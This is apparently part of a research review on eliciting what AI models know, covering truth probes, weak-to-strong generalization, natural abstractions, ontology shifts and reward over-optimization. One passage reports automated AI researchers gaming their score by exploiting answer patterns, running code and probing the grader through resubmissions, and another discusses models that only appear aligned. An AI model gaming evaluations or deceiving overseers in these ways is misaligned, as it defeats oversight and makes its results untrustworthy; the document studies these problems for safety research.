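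Canavan and colleagues found that telling the model in the prompt which feature to judge did not reliably make the methods track that feature. They tested this with political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method sorted the statements by political leaning. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except ensembles of PCA probes, which combine many directions, still matched political leaning more closely than accuracy. When the prompt asked whether an online comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting tracked toxicity at least about as closely as explicitness. These experiments used the 8-billion-parameter model, and a stronger one might follow the question better.

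Unbalanced data create a problem for CCS in particular. If every statement in the training set is correct, all the "Yes" versions are true and all the "No" versions are false. Subtracting each group's average then removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between the words. As expected, CCS and PCA did much worse when trained only on correct maths solutions. By the same logic, they should have failed when trained only on wrong solutions, but they did as well as on balanced data or better, which surprised the researchers.

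To imitate a search for something rare, such as a backdoor, Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. They scored each method by AUROC. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe scored above 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the larger model, an impressive result for a probe that had learned from comparisons of numbers, and the imbalance couldn't affect it because it never trained on the commands. With the smaller model it scored only 0.67, while CCS could reach 0.75 on balanced data. (A weaker model had written some of the commands in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so some scores may partly reflect who wrote the commands.)

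For unanswerable questions, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give the solutions high or low scores and the opinions scores in the middle. They measured this with the ratio

$$R = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

where $G$ is the set of scores for maths, $P$ is the set for politics, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ are their averages. If a method treats both sets alike, $R$ is 0.5. If it gives every opinion the average maths score, $R$ is 1. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 0.6, although some ranked correct solutions above wrong ones with an AUROC of more than 0.8. Bootstrapped prompting judged the maths well but was overconfident about the opinions. CCS separated maths from politics, which nobody had asked it to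 do.

Canavan and colleagues hoped to improve on these results by combining methods. They trained one probe simultaneously on the CCS loss for the hard data and on correct labels for the easy data, so that the easy labels could exclude irrelevant concepts. They also built ensembles that weighted many probes by either their agreement with one another or their accuracy on the easy data. These methods sometimes did better, as the PCA ensembles did on political statements, but none was reliable across all the tests. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) had proposed sorting the activations into clusters and subtracting each cluster's average from its activations. This made no appreciable difference when the prompt contained a professor's answer.

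The study didn't test finetuning or weak-to-strong training, which might work better, but it did help the unsupervised probes by using correct labels to decide which end of each one meant "true". Canavan and colleagues are most concerned that such failures would go unnoticed. A method that had sorted statements by political leaning would produce the same confident, consistent scores as one that had sorted them by truth, and an overseer without correct labels couldn't tell the difference.

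### AI agents looking for better methods

The automated researchers that reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences drew on several of these ideas. One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, begins by running CCS on the strong model. It labels as "correct" the end of the probe that agrees with most of the weak labels, then trains the student mainly on examples where CCS and the weak supervisor agree. It then makes small random changes to the student and favours those that make the student's choices confident and independent of the order in which the two responses appear. The method still uses the weak labels, but it also relies heavily on consistency.

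Another method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, based partly on the strong model's predictions, and trains the student on corrected labels. It has a PGR of 0.78.

The gains carried over only partly to other tasks. Anthropic tried the two highest-scoring methods on maths and code without changing their design. The best one improved on the human team's results for both. The runner-up reached 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code. According to the technical report by Wen and colleagues, the code results got worse because the method relied on the strong model's untrained answers, which were much weaker there.

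Anthropic's announcement and the technical report differ on which method was tried on Claude Sonnet 4, where the improvement was within the noise. The announcement describes it as the most effective method, while the report identifies it as the one that corrects labels, which had a PGR of 0.78. If the report is right, the trial provides little evidence about the method that reached 0.97. The researchers attribute the failure to the base model, whose preferences between responses were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they elicited those preferences badly, because they asked only for a one-word choice between A and B.

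The automated researchers also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On maths, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak supervisor. On code, they ran the programs to see whether they worked. They could also recover correct labels by changing a single prediction, resubmitting and checking whether the PGR went up. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. Limiting the number of submissions prevented such tricks only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Testing on different data didn't reliably expose them either, because methods that exploited patterns in the maths and code datasets also scored well on test questions that were harder or came from other sources.

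## Natural abstractions: whether an AI would share human concepts

An elicitation method can find the intended concept only if the model has it. Probes can test this for a particular model, but they can't show what a future model will represent. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which gives a general reason to expect AI systems to share many human concepts.

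### The hypothesis

An abstraction here is a summary of something complicated that keeps the information useful for prediction. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world can be summarized this way, that many kinds of learner converge on roughly the same summaries, and that most everyday human concepts are among them.

Objects can be summarized compactly because most of their details have no predictable effect on anything far away. In AXRP's podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), Wentworth gives the example of a water bottle, which contains an enormous number of particles but whose position and orientation take only about six numbers to describe. Noise wipes out nearly all other information about the bottle before it can affect someone across the room.

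No brain or neural network can keep track of every particle, so each has to use summaries. If only a few summaries predict well, different learners will tend to find the same ones.

As evidence that people share such concepts, Wentworth points out that babies can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible million-bit images, and a learner with no expectations about what words mean would need to be told whether each one shows an apple. Babies must therefore already have a short list of candidate concepts, and need only learn which one the word refers to. Weak labels are similarly supposed to identify a concept that the strong model already has.

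If the hypothesis is right, it supports the representation claim. It may also support the salience claim, since a concept a model uses for many predictions should be easy to elicit. It doesn't support the selection claim, because training can still favour a rival concept.

### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a mathematical condition under which two minds must share a concept. A latent is a variable that a model doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe, such as a coin's probability of landing heads.

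Imagine flipping a coin of unknown bias 2,000 times and dividing the flips into two batches of 1,000, $X_1$ and $X_2$. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it meets two conditions. Mediation means that the batches are independent of each other once $\Lambda$ is known:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

Redundancy means that either batch is enough to work out $\Lambda$. In the approximate version,

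$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \le \varepsilon$$

where $H(\Lambda \mid X_1)$ is the average uncertainty about $\Lambda$, in bits, that remains after seeing the first batch.

| Possible summary | Makes the batches independent? | Recoverable from either batch? |
|---|---|---|
| Full record of the first batch | Yes | No |
| Whether the first batch had more heads than tails | No | Nearly always |
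| The coin's bias | Yes | Approximately |

The full record includes details the batches don't share, such as the order of the first 1,000 flips, which nobody could reconstruct from the second 1,000. The majority leaves out some of what they do share, since someone who knows only that heads came up more often would still learn about the second batch from hearing that the first had 900 heads. The bias contains what the batches have in common and almost nothing else. If it is 0.7, each batch will have about 700 heads, give or take 15 or so, and either batch gives a good estimate of the bias.

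The main theorem is that any latent that satisfies mediation determines any latent that satisfies redundancy. A redundant latent can be worked out from each of the two batches separately, so it is information they share, and the mediating latent contains everything they share. If the conditions hold only approximately, with errors $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$, the remaining uncertainty about the redundant latent given the mediating one is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$.

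Wentworth and Lorell calculate this for the coin, assuming that every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. An observer who has seen the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side had the majority in the first. Mediation holds exactly, so the theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, compared with 1 bit for a guess. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair.

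### When a concept carries over to another mind

Wentworth and Lorell then consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$ but may explain them with different latents. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could work out the value of hers. She knows only that Bob's latent accounts for everything the two observations have in common.

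Alice has this guarantee only if her latent is natural. A natural latent is enough because Bob's latent is a mediator and therefore determines hers. It is also necessary because Bob is allowed to memorise either $X_1$ or $X_2$ and use it as his latent. Alice's latent therefore has to be recoverable from each of them, which is the redundancy condition. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result.

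Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's standard physical example of a concept that is stable across ontologies, where an ontology is the set of things and properties a mind uses to describe the world. Any sizeable chunk of a gas at equilibrium is enough to estimate its temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk reveal almost nothing about a distant one. An AI that described the gas in completely different terms would still have the information needed to work out the temperature.

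The theorem doesn't show that natural latents are common, or that the concept an overseer cares about is one. The physical picture of information spreading over a distance also fits some concepts badly. Wentworth says in the AXRP interview that his framework doesn't handle mathematical abstractions at all, though he expects it to generalize. Whether a program has a backdoor depends largely on the logic of the code, so the concept of security may be closer to a mathematical concept than to the concept of a water bottle.

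### Alignment by default

Wentworth had already applied the hypothesis to alignment in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He estimated about a 10% chance that ordinary deep learning, without special effort, would produce an AI that pursues human values.

A system can contain a concept without making it easy to find. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people could predict everything they do, so in some sense it would contain their values. But nobody could point to the part of the simulation that represents those values and tell an AI to pursue it. Real networks can't simulate every molecule, so they must use summaries, and researchers have found simple representations of concepts such as "tree" in networks that nobody trained to recognise trees. Wentworth gives a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict will end up with a similarly simple representation of human values.

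Developers then train the system on data about what people want. These data are always an imperfect proxy for human values, and a system that learned to predict them perfectly would learn how people produce them, including the mistakes people make. Wentworth hopes the data are too noisy for the system to learn this process. The system might then predict the data best by using the representation of human values it already has.

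This requires data good enough to point to human values but too poor to reveal the process that generated the data. Wentworth warns that such data may not exist. The invented numbers from the code-review example show how this could happen. The concept "uses a well-known library" started 600 bits ahead of security and lost half a bit per label, so security overtook it after 1,200 labels. A perfect simulator of the reviewers started 1,000 bits behind security and overtook it after about 2,130 labels. Security therefore led between 1,200 and about 2,130 labels. If the simulator had started only 500 bits behind, it would have overtaken security after about 1,070 labels, and security would never have led.

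Wentworth gives this stage a 10–20% chance of success, assuming the system has a simple representation of human values. Multiplying that range by 70% gives 7–14%, which matches his overall estimate. In the discussion of the essay, he added that the strategy fails if training reaches the best possible score on its objective, so the strategy depends on weak optimization or limited data.

Developers could try many objectives and keep the systems that seem to behave well. But this selects for systems that look aligned in the developers' eyes, and Wentworth considers deception of this kind the most likely way for the plan to fail. If the plan did work, the AI would have a basically correct model of human values, and people could use it to help align its successors, but they couldn't be sure that the plan had worked.

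Three years after Wentworth, Burns and colleagues made nearly the same argument. In both, pretraining supplies the concept, imperfect labels pick it out, and the danger is that the model learns to predict the labeller instead. The main difference is that Burns and colleagues treat wrong labels as something the student has to overcome, while Wentworth argues that noise helps to hide the labelling process. The experiments by Burns and colleagues give Wentworth some support, because students were less likely to learn random mistakes than systematic ones. But people's mistakes may be too predictable to a language model to hide the labelling process.

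### Human values and the things people value

Wentworth is fairly confident that the inputs to human values are natural abstractions, because people care about things like trees, cars and other people, not about quantum fields or random collections of atoms. He is much less confident about the values themselves, which vary more between cultures than the concept of a tree does. His essay *Alignment By Default* is easy to read as a claim that human values are a natural abstraction, and he later said that almost everyone he had talked to about it had missed this distinction.

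This makes the hypothesis more plausible but less useful for alignment. In the case of the nurse and the dying patient, a model might share our concepts of pain, death and a medical protocol without sharing our view of how to weigh them. A model that already has these concepts needs fewer examples to learn how people weigh them, because it doesn't have to learn what pain is at the same time. But it still has to learn the weighing from the labels, and it can learn the wrong one from them.

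Another problem is that other natural concepts may compete with the intended one. People's opinions affect what they buy, write and vote for, so "what people approve of" may be just as natural a concept as anything they value. Wentworth acknowledges that most simple measures of human values are probably closer to some other natural abstraction. For example, if a model were trained on what people call ethical on Twitter, the closest concept would probably involve signalling. He also expects natural abstractions to be fairly distinct from one another, with few near neighbours. That would help limit the number of competing concepts, but the labels could still fit one of them best.

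### Gaps in the theory

In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) reviewed Wentworth's work to date. They found the general idea plausible but argued that his theorems were weak evidence for it. None showed that training leads a system to use natural abstractions, or that these abstractions are distinct rather than blending into one another. There had also been few experiments, although Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim.

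Their objection about encoding matters most for weak-to-strong generalization. The theorems concern how much information one variable contains about another, not how hard it is to extract. Encryption, for example, can preserve all the information in a message, but someone without the key can't read it. Likewise, a model's activations could determine whether a program is secure even if the answer is impractical to compute from them. In work on eliciting latent knowledge, this is the case in which a direct translator exists but is too complicated for training to find. Wentworth agreed with the objection and said he was working on it. His 2025 theorem with Lorell still guarantees only that one latent is a function of another.

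The definitions also depend on how someone divides the world into parts. Chan and colleagues describe two particles that are either both on the left or both on the right. Physicists use two descriptions of such a pair: the particles' two positions, or the pair's centre and the distance between the particles. In the first description, each position reveals which side the particles are on, so that information is redundant. In the second, only the centre reveals the side, so the information is no longer redundant.

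Wentworth replied that things in our universe interact mainly with what is near them, which is a strong reason to prefer variables that describe separate places. This argument seems reasonable for a gas, though one of the critics remained sceptical because the centre of mass is an ordinary variable. It is less clear what would count as separate places in a computer program or a moral dilemma. The 2025 theorem avoids the problem by assuming that the two agents agree on how to divide what they observe.

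Wentworth's earlier "telephone theorem" showed that, over an unlimited distance, only information passed on almost perfectly at each step remains relevant. But most useful concepts matter over limited distances. The speed of a spinning gear, for example, matters to someone standing beside it but not to someone in another galaxy. Wentworth accepted this criticism too, and the theorem about Alice and Bob partly addresses it by covering two finite sets of observations, with explicit limits on the error.

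A different objection is that naturalness depends on the observer. *Abstractions are not Natural* is one of several critiques in this area. A defender could answer that even a system whose goal depends on the exact position of one gas molecule would need the concept of pressure, because the molecule's starting position soon stops being useful for predicting where it will be later. But different summaries might still be useful to a system with better instruments, more computing power, or a shorter span of time to predict.

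Some human categories also change as people learn more. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth was asked about whales, which people once classed as fish. He replied that a whale is on the edge of both the fish and the mammal clusters. Its body shape resembles a fish's, but its genes and metabolism make "mammal" more useful to most biologists. So a natural concept can have a clear centre and uncertain edges, and new information can change which concept is most useful for a case at the edge. A company that relies on an AI to judge unfamiliar programs will be asking it about such cases.

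### Evidence that neural networks converge

Older evidence was mixed on whether neural networks learn the same concepts. Chan and colleagues cite studies that found similar circuits in different image networks, but also a 2014 study in which some features appeared in only one network. In a 2019 study, separate training runs of the language model BERT generalized differently. A 2023 study of small networks found different representations even when the architecture and the order of the data were the same.

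*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola, 2024) makes the best-known claim that models' representations converge. It proposes that as models become more capable, their representations approach a shared statistical picture of the world, even if some learn from text and others from images.

Researchers can compare two networks by giving both the same inputs and checking which inputs each network represents as similar. They can't compare the activations number by number, because each network arranges its information in its own way. One method finds each input's ten nearest neighbours in both networks and computes the average fraction that the two sets share. If they share four of the ten on average, the score is 0.4. With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01.

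Huh and colleagues found a clear trend for better models to be more alike when they used a nearest-neighbour measure. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that this result did not extend to other measures. Using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the overall pattern of similarities among all the inputs, Huh and colleagues reported only "a very weak trend of alignment between models".

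*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Making a network deeper or wider can raise its similarity score with another network even if their representations are no more alike. For example, if researchers compare every pair of layers and report the best match, two 12-layer networks have 144 chances of a high score and two 40-layer networks have 1,600.

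To correct for this, they compared each score with scores obtained after randomly shuffling the pairing of inputs between the two networks. Shuffling removes any real correspondence, so any remaining similarity is an artefact. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trends in CKA and two other overall measures largely disappeared after this correction, while the trends in three nearest-neighbour measures remained. The networks increasingly agreed on which inputs were neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours were.

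Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on local relationships rather than on a single overall structure. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* cautions that the measures of local and overall similarity differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so it's still unclear how to interpret the contrast between their results.

Local agreement between models would be useful for weak-to-strong generalization. The theory of how students correct mistakes surrounded by correct labels requires the student to treat similar cases alike. If capable models all represent one injection flaw as most similar to another, that is some evidence that the similarity is real and not a quirk of one network. But local agreement doesn't show that models have a single concept of security that covers injection flaws, memory errors and weak cryptography. The studies of probes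 for correct answers give a reason to doubt that they do, because they found nearly unrelated directions for different tasks.

### What convergence shows about models that surpass people

Wentworth and Lorell treat the similarity between neural networks as evidence that minds tend to converge on the same concepts. But most of the language models that researchers compare learned from overlapping collections of human writing, so they may agree because they absorbed the same human concepts, and they could have absorbed the same mistakes too. Goel and colleagues found that models' errors become more similar as the models improve, which is a reason to take the possibility of shared mistakes seriously. If "commonly believed" is a useful concept for predicting text, models should converge on it as well as on "true".

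Agreement between text and image models is better evidence because the two kinds of data are so different, but people still chose what to write about and what to photograph. Systems that learn without human examples provide a stricter test. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, developed some of the concepts that human players use. This suggests that the game itself makes those concepts useful. However, chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, and most tasks people want to supervise have neither.

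A more capable system might also have concepts that people don't. One version of the hypothesis holds that general-purpose minds can learn all the natural abstractions, so an AI's concepts wouldn't be fundamentally alien to us. Chan and colleagues caution that a larger system may track things in more detail than people can handle. Even an abstraction that is compact compared with the world can be far too large for a human brain.

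A related limit of the theorem about Alice and Bob is that it assumes both agents make the same predictions about the observations in question. A person and an AI may agree well enough about where a water bottle will be in a minute, and if the person's concept of the bottle is natural, the AI's model should determine it. But people want a superhuman model for cases where it predicts better than they do, such as predicting what a million-line program will do when someone attacks it. In those cases their predictions differ from the model's, so the theorem no longer guarantees that their concepts carry over.

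## When the model's concept differs from human intent

A model's concept can differ slightly from a person's and still be close enough to rely on. But even if the representation, salience and selection claims all hold for the company with the code reviewers, the intent claim can still fail in at least five ways, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

### Approval instead of value

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth imagines an AI that tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one world, there is a genocide in a remote country. Few of the pictures show any sign of it, so the person ranks that world about as high as one without a genocide. When mass graves do appear, usually in pictures of news reports, the person ranks the world lower. The AI concludes that the person wants mass killings to stay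 out of the news.

The AI has learned a coherent concept, "worlds this person approves of after seeing the pictures", which may predict the rankings very accurately. If the AI also had a separate concept of what the person values, this would be a failure of selection, like the human simulator. It's a failure of intent if approval is the closest concept the AI has to what the person values.

Wentworth describes the person as someone who maximizes expected utility. The utility $u$ depends on things the person can't observe directly, $Z$, such as whether strangers are happy. The person can report only an estimate:

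$$\mathbb{E}\big[u(Z) \mid \text{what the person sees}\big]$$

The person wants the true value, $u(Z)$, to be high, not just the estimate of it. Suppose happiness is worth 1 and misery 0, and the person thinks 90% of smiling people are happy. A photograph of a smile then gets an estimate of 0.9, even if the smile is forced and the true value is 0. An AI can raise the estimate either by making people happier or by finding more convincing smiles.

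Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures doesn't solve this problem, because they can't work out all the consequences. Some actions may not even fit their understanding of the world, as genetic engineering wouldn't have fit that of premodern thinkers. Observing people's behavior isn't enough either, because someone can care about the happiness of people they will never meet or affect, and nothing they do will reveal it. Giving labelers more information would help, but only to the extent that they can understand it.

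### A different boundary on familiar cases

A model can also classify cases differently than people intend, even when people understand those cases completely. Berger discusses the American court case *Bronston v. United States*, in which an examiner asked Bronston whether he had ever had accounts in Swiss banks. He replied that his company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but his answer suggested that he had never had a personal account, when in fact he had.

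*Truthful AI* (2021) defines an honest AI system as one that avoids asserting anything it doesn't believe, and Burns and colleagues use much the same definition. *The MASK Benchmark* defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's belief, though it notes that some definitions also require an intent to mislead. Bronston believed what he said, but many people would still call his answer dishonest. A strong student that had learned "never assert what you don't believe" could therefore satisfy its developers' definition and still answer as he did.

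Berger tested how truth probes classify misleading answers. He trained the probes on the same true and false statements, presented either alone or as answers to questions, and tested them on 97 sets of answers. Each set contained an honest answer, a lie and an answer that was misleading without being false. The table gives the range of results across three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

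| Format of the training statements | Lies flagged | Misleading answers flagged | Honest answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 79–84% | 47–57% | 18–28% |
| As answers to questions | 65–84% | 64–82% | 5–19% |

The first kind of probe tracks neither "false" nor "deceptive", since it flags about half of the misleading answers. Changing only the format raised that share by about 21 percentage points on average. Some of the misleading answers were irrelevant, such as a remark about what African predators hunt in reply to a question about what hippos eat. The second kind of probe may have detected that the answer didn't fit the question.

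Probes can also produce false positives. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that a general deception probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. In a test where a model spoke for Boeing, the researchers suspected that the probe might treat telling the truth as deceptive if the role called for a lie.

This is the easiest of the five kinds of mismatch to fix, because people can label the cases if they think to include them. If every example of dishonesty in the training data is an outright lie, the labels don't determine how to classify Bronston's answer.

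### How human and model concepts compare

To study where people draw such boundaries, psychologists in the 1970s asked them to rate how well various things fitted a category. A robin is a typical bird, for example, and a dress is a more typical item of clothing than a sticking plaster. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) used three datasets from these experiments, with 1,049 items in 34 categories, to test more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters.

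The researchers first sorted each model's internal representations of the words into as many groups as people had used. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (a perfect match with the human categories), the models typically reached about 0.55 in their best layer. The researchers then checked whether more typical members were closer to the category's name, for example whether "robin" was closer to "bird" than "penguin" was. The rank correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2 for most models, but 0.38 for BERT, a much older and smaller model.

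These models had roughly the right categories but differed from people on which members are central. That is a concern for the intent claim, because people will need models mostly for judging unusual cases. But the distance between two words inside a network is a crude measure of typicality, and the model might store typicality in another form. The method also requires access to a model's internals, so Shani and colleagues couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

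Studies of everyday objects have found a closer match between models' concepts and people's. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million judgements from models about sets of three objects, drawn from a pool of 1,854. They summarised the judgements with 66 dimensions, most of which people could interpret, and found that the objects clustered much as they do for people. The dimensions also matched activity in several regions of the human brain, though the researchers describe the two kinds of representation as "not identical". *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports similar agreement with human behaviour and brain activity for models trained only on text.

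How closely a model's concept matches people's depends on which aspect of the concept researchers measure. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared models' ratings of about 4,442 words with people's ratings, using how closely individual people agreed with each other as the standard. GPT-4 met that standard on all seven dimensions unrelated to the senses or movement, such as how emotionally arousing a word is, but on only four of six sensory dimensions and two of five movement dimensions. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM and Gemini did worse.

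*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) is the most relevant comparison between models and people for moral and legal concepts. It tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on abstract words such as "justice". In one experiment, each model listed four things that came to mind for each of 293 nouns. The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds, including emotions and word associations, and compared how often each kind came up for each noun. No model had an average correlation with people above 0.37, while two groups of people would have a correlation of about 0.97. The models gave more word associations than people did and mentioned emotions less often, and larger models did no better.

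But when the researchers asked the models to rate 751 nouns directly on 14 dimensions, including emotion and morality, the best model's agreement with people reached 0.76, compared with about 0.89 between groups of people. Larger models did better. So the models seem to have much of the human concept without using it spontaneously, a problem of salience that good labels might help with. The remaining gap is better evidence of a real difference in the concept, but it doesn't show how often that difference would change a verdict.

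Larger models may not close such gaps. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that the size of image networks had essentially no effect on how well they matched people's judgements of similarity, while the training data and objective mattered much more. The networks represented food and animals well, but not royalty or sport. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) found that image networks relied mainly on how objects look, while people relied more on what they mean. Two systems can therefore agree about most photographs for different reasons, and the difference will matter when an object's appearance is a poor guide to its meaning.

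### Concepts with no counterpart

Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. The person wants ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are, but ghosts don't exist. An AI that adopted the person's view of the world would make bad predictions. If it used its own, more accurate view, it would have nothing to apply the person's values to.

Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. People's values concern things in their own model of the world, such as trees, friends and ghosts. An AI has to work out which things, if any, in the world or in its own model of it correspond to these. Wentworth adds that nobody has a good account of what "correspond" means here.

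The company could face this problem in practice. A backdoor is usually a weakness that somebody put into a program on purpose. Suppose AI systems come to write nearly all code, and a strong model describes programs only by which inputs produce which outputs. It might represent every weakness in detail but have no variable for whether a weakness was intentional, and perhaps there would be no fact about that either. The reviewers' labels would still train it to say "backdoor" or "no backdoor", based on whichever variable came closest.

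*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) points out that an AI can have the same difficulty with its own goals. Suppose programmers give an AI the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the AI then replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new ontology may contain no clearly defined atoms, in which case the goal no longer determines which states are good. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

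He proposed a way to carry the goal over. For each state $s$ in the new ontology, the AI assigns probabilities $\phi(o \mid s)$ to the old states $o$ that it might correspond to. The value of the new state is then the average of the old values:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_o \phi(o \mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(o)$$

The AI chooses $\phi$ together with a translation in the other direction. It looks for the pair that lets each ontology best reproduce the other's predictions about what an action will do and what the AI will observe.

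De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The best translation matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and matched the new middle square about equally with the old second and third squares. The agent therefore still wanted to be at the right-hand end.

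If the agent had instead wanted to stand on the second square, the same translation would have given the new middle square a value of about 0.5, though nobody had chosen that value. The procedure finds the best structural match between two ontologies, and that match may not preserve what the programmers cared about. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies.

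His physical example may be one of the easier ones. Wentworth and Lorell argue that temperature carries over to other ontologies, but their argument doesn't extend to ghosts, and it's unclear whether it extends to the concept of doing something "on purpose".

### Agreement that ends under optimization

A concept can also match human intent on almost every ordinary case and fail when someone uses it to choose the best of many options. Suppose one model writes programs and another scores them by its elicited concept of a good program. One program in 1,000 gets the top score by mistake, one in 10,000 deserves it, and all other scores are correct.

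The score is therefore wrong about only 0.1% of ordinary programs. A test on 500 of them would more likely than not find no mistakes at all. But in a million programs, 1,000 get the top score by mistake and 100 deserve it, so the share of top-scored programs that are wrong is

$$\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000 + 100} \approx 91\%$$

How much this matters depends on how hard the company searches. Suppose it generates a number of programs and uses the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random.

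| Programs generated | Chance of using one with a mistaken top score | Chance of using one with a deserved top score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9% | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 9% |

The result also depends on how rare good programs are. If one program in 100 deserved the top score, only about 9% of the programs that received it would be scored wrongly. The danger is greatest when excellent answers are rarer than scoring errors, as in the tasks people most want a superhuman model to do. The damage depends on the wrongly scored programs themselves, which may be mediocre or dangerous.

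Researchers have measured this effect in reward models, where they call it over-optimization. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as the stage at which raising the reward model's score lowers the true reward. In the classic experiment, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and trained a second reward model, the proxy, on its labels. When they optimized a language model against the proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score rose at first and then fell.

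For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed a simple formula:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the original, so it measures how far training has moved the model. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy's size and training data. The score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. If the formula held that far, the score would return to its starting value at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times the distance to the peak.

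Later methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, but they can still over-optimize. Rafailov and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the same formula fitted these methods well, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. One cause is a familiar rival concept, length. Better answers are often longer, and smaller models in particular exaggerated this pattern. Correcting for length didn't prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

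More labels might delay the peak, but nobody can yet reliably predict by how much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes that Gao and colleagues didn't find an explicit law for the number of labels, and it presents accurate laws as a goal for future work.

A follow-up to Wentworth's essay, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), argues that an approximate value function is almost never good enough to optimize. The invented example suggests this is too strong as a general rule, because a small error does little harm when good options are common or the search is short. The follow-up also points out that even a perfect model of human judgement would lead an optimizer to options that look good to people, which aren't always good.

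### When intent does not settle the case

Sometimes humans have no settled judgment for the model's concept to match. Suppose a messaging company promised its customers years ago that no one would read their messages, and an AI system now scans those messages for fraud. The people who made the promise may never have considered whether software could count as "someone". Asking them now might not help, since one could say that only human readers count and another that any system that can understand a message does.

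The same can happen with an everyday concept. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) uses hate speech as its example of a contested boundary, because even trained annotators systematically disagree about it. Two annotators might agree on every fact about a comedian's joke, including who was in the audience and what the comedian meant, and still label it differently.

In examples like these, people who fully understood the case would still disagree about the verdict, and one person's answer might depend on who explained the case to them. The intent claim is then neither true nor false until someone specifies whose verdict counts and what kind of explanation they should get first. The best answer may be that the question is unsettled, but a model trained on yes-or-no labels can't give that answer. De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their view of the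 world changes. This could show which verdicts most people would come to accept, though it wouldn't make them agree.

### Why a high PGR would not reveal the problem

If the "correct" labels encode the wrong concept, so does the strong ceiling, and a student's PGR can be perfect.

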